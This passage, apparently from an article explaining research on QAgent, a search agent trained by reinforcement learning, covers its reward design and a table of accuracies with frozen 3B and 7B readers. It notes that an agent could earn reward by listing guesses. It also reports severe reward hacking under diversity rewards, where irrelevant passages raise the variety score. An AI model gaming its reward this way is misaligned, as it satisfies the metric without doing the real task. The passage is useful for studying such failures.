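EM is 1 if the frozen model's answer contains the reference answer, and Hit is 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in QAgent's rollout. QAgent can no longer earn the larger part of the reward by reading well, because the frozen model does the reading. But as the team defines Hit, an agent could earn the smaller part, 0.5, by writing a list of guesses that includes the right answer.

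The team tested the documents on five sets of questions, with frozen models of two sizes writing the answers. These are average accuracies, in per cent:

| Source of documents | 3B model answers | 7B model answers |
|---|---|---|
| One plain search | 23.88 | 26.65 |
| Search-R1 | 24.64 | 28.15 |
| QAgent, untrained | 24.82 | 26.95 |
| QAgent, after the first stage | 26.63 | 29.82 |
| QAgent, after both stages | 29.23 | 31.94 |

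The second stage added 2.6 points with the smaller model as reader and 2.1 with the larger one. QAgent had trained with the smaller reader, so the gain with the larger one suggests that it didn't just learn what suits the smaller one, though both come from the Qwen2.5 family. The team did not report a run that continued the first stage for equally long, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

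A further test supports the team's explanation. When the team gave the agents from both stages the same document for each question, the agent from the first stage answered better. After the second stage, QAgent was worse at answering from a document, but its documents were more useful to other models, which was the purpose of changing the judge.

Jiang, Shen and colleagues also tried rewarding QAgent for finding more varied passages and penalising overlap between them. Even with the new judge, each attempt led to severe reward hacking. The researchers warn that an agent can raise its variety score by collecting irrelevant passages.
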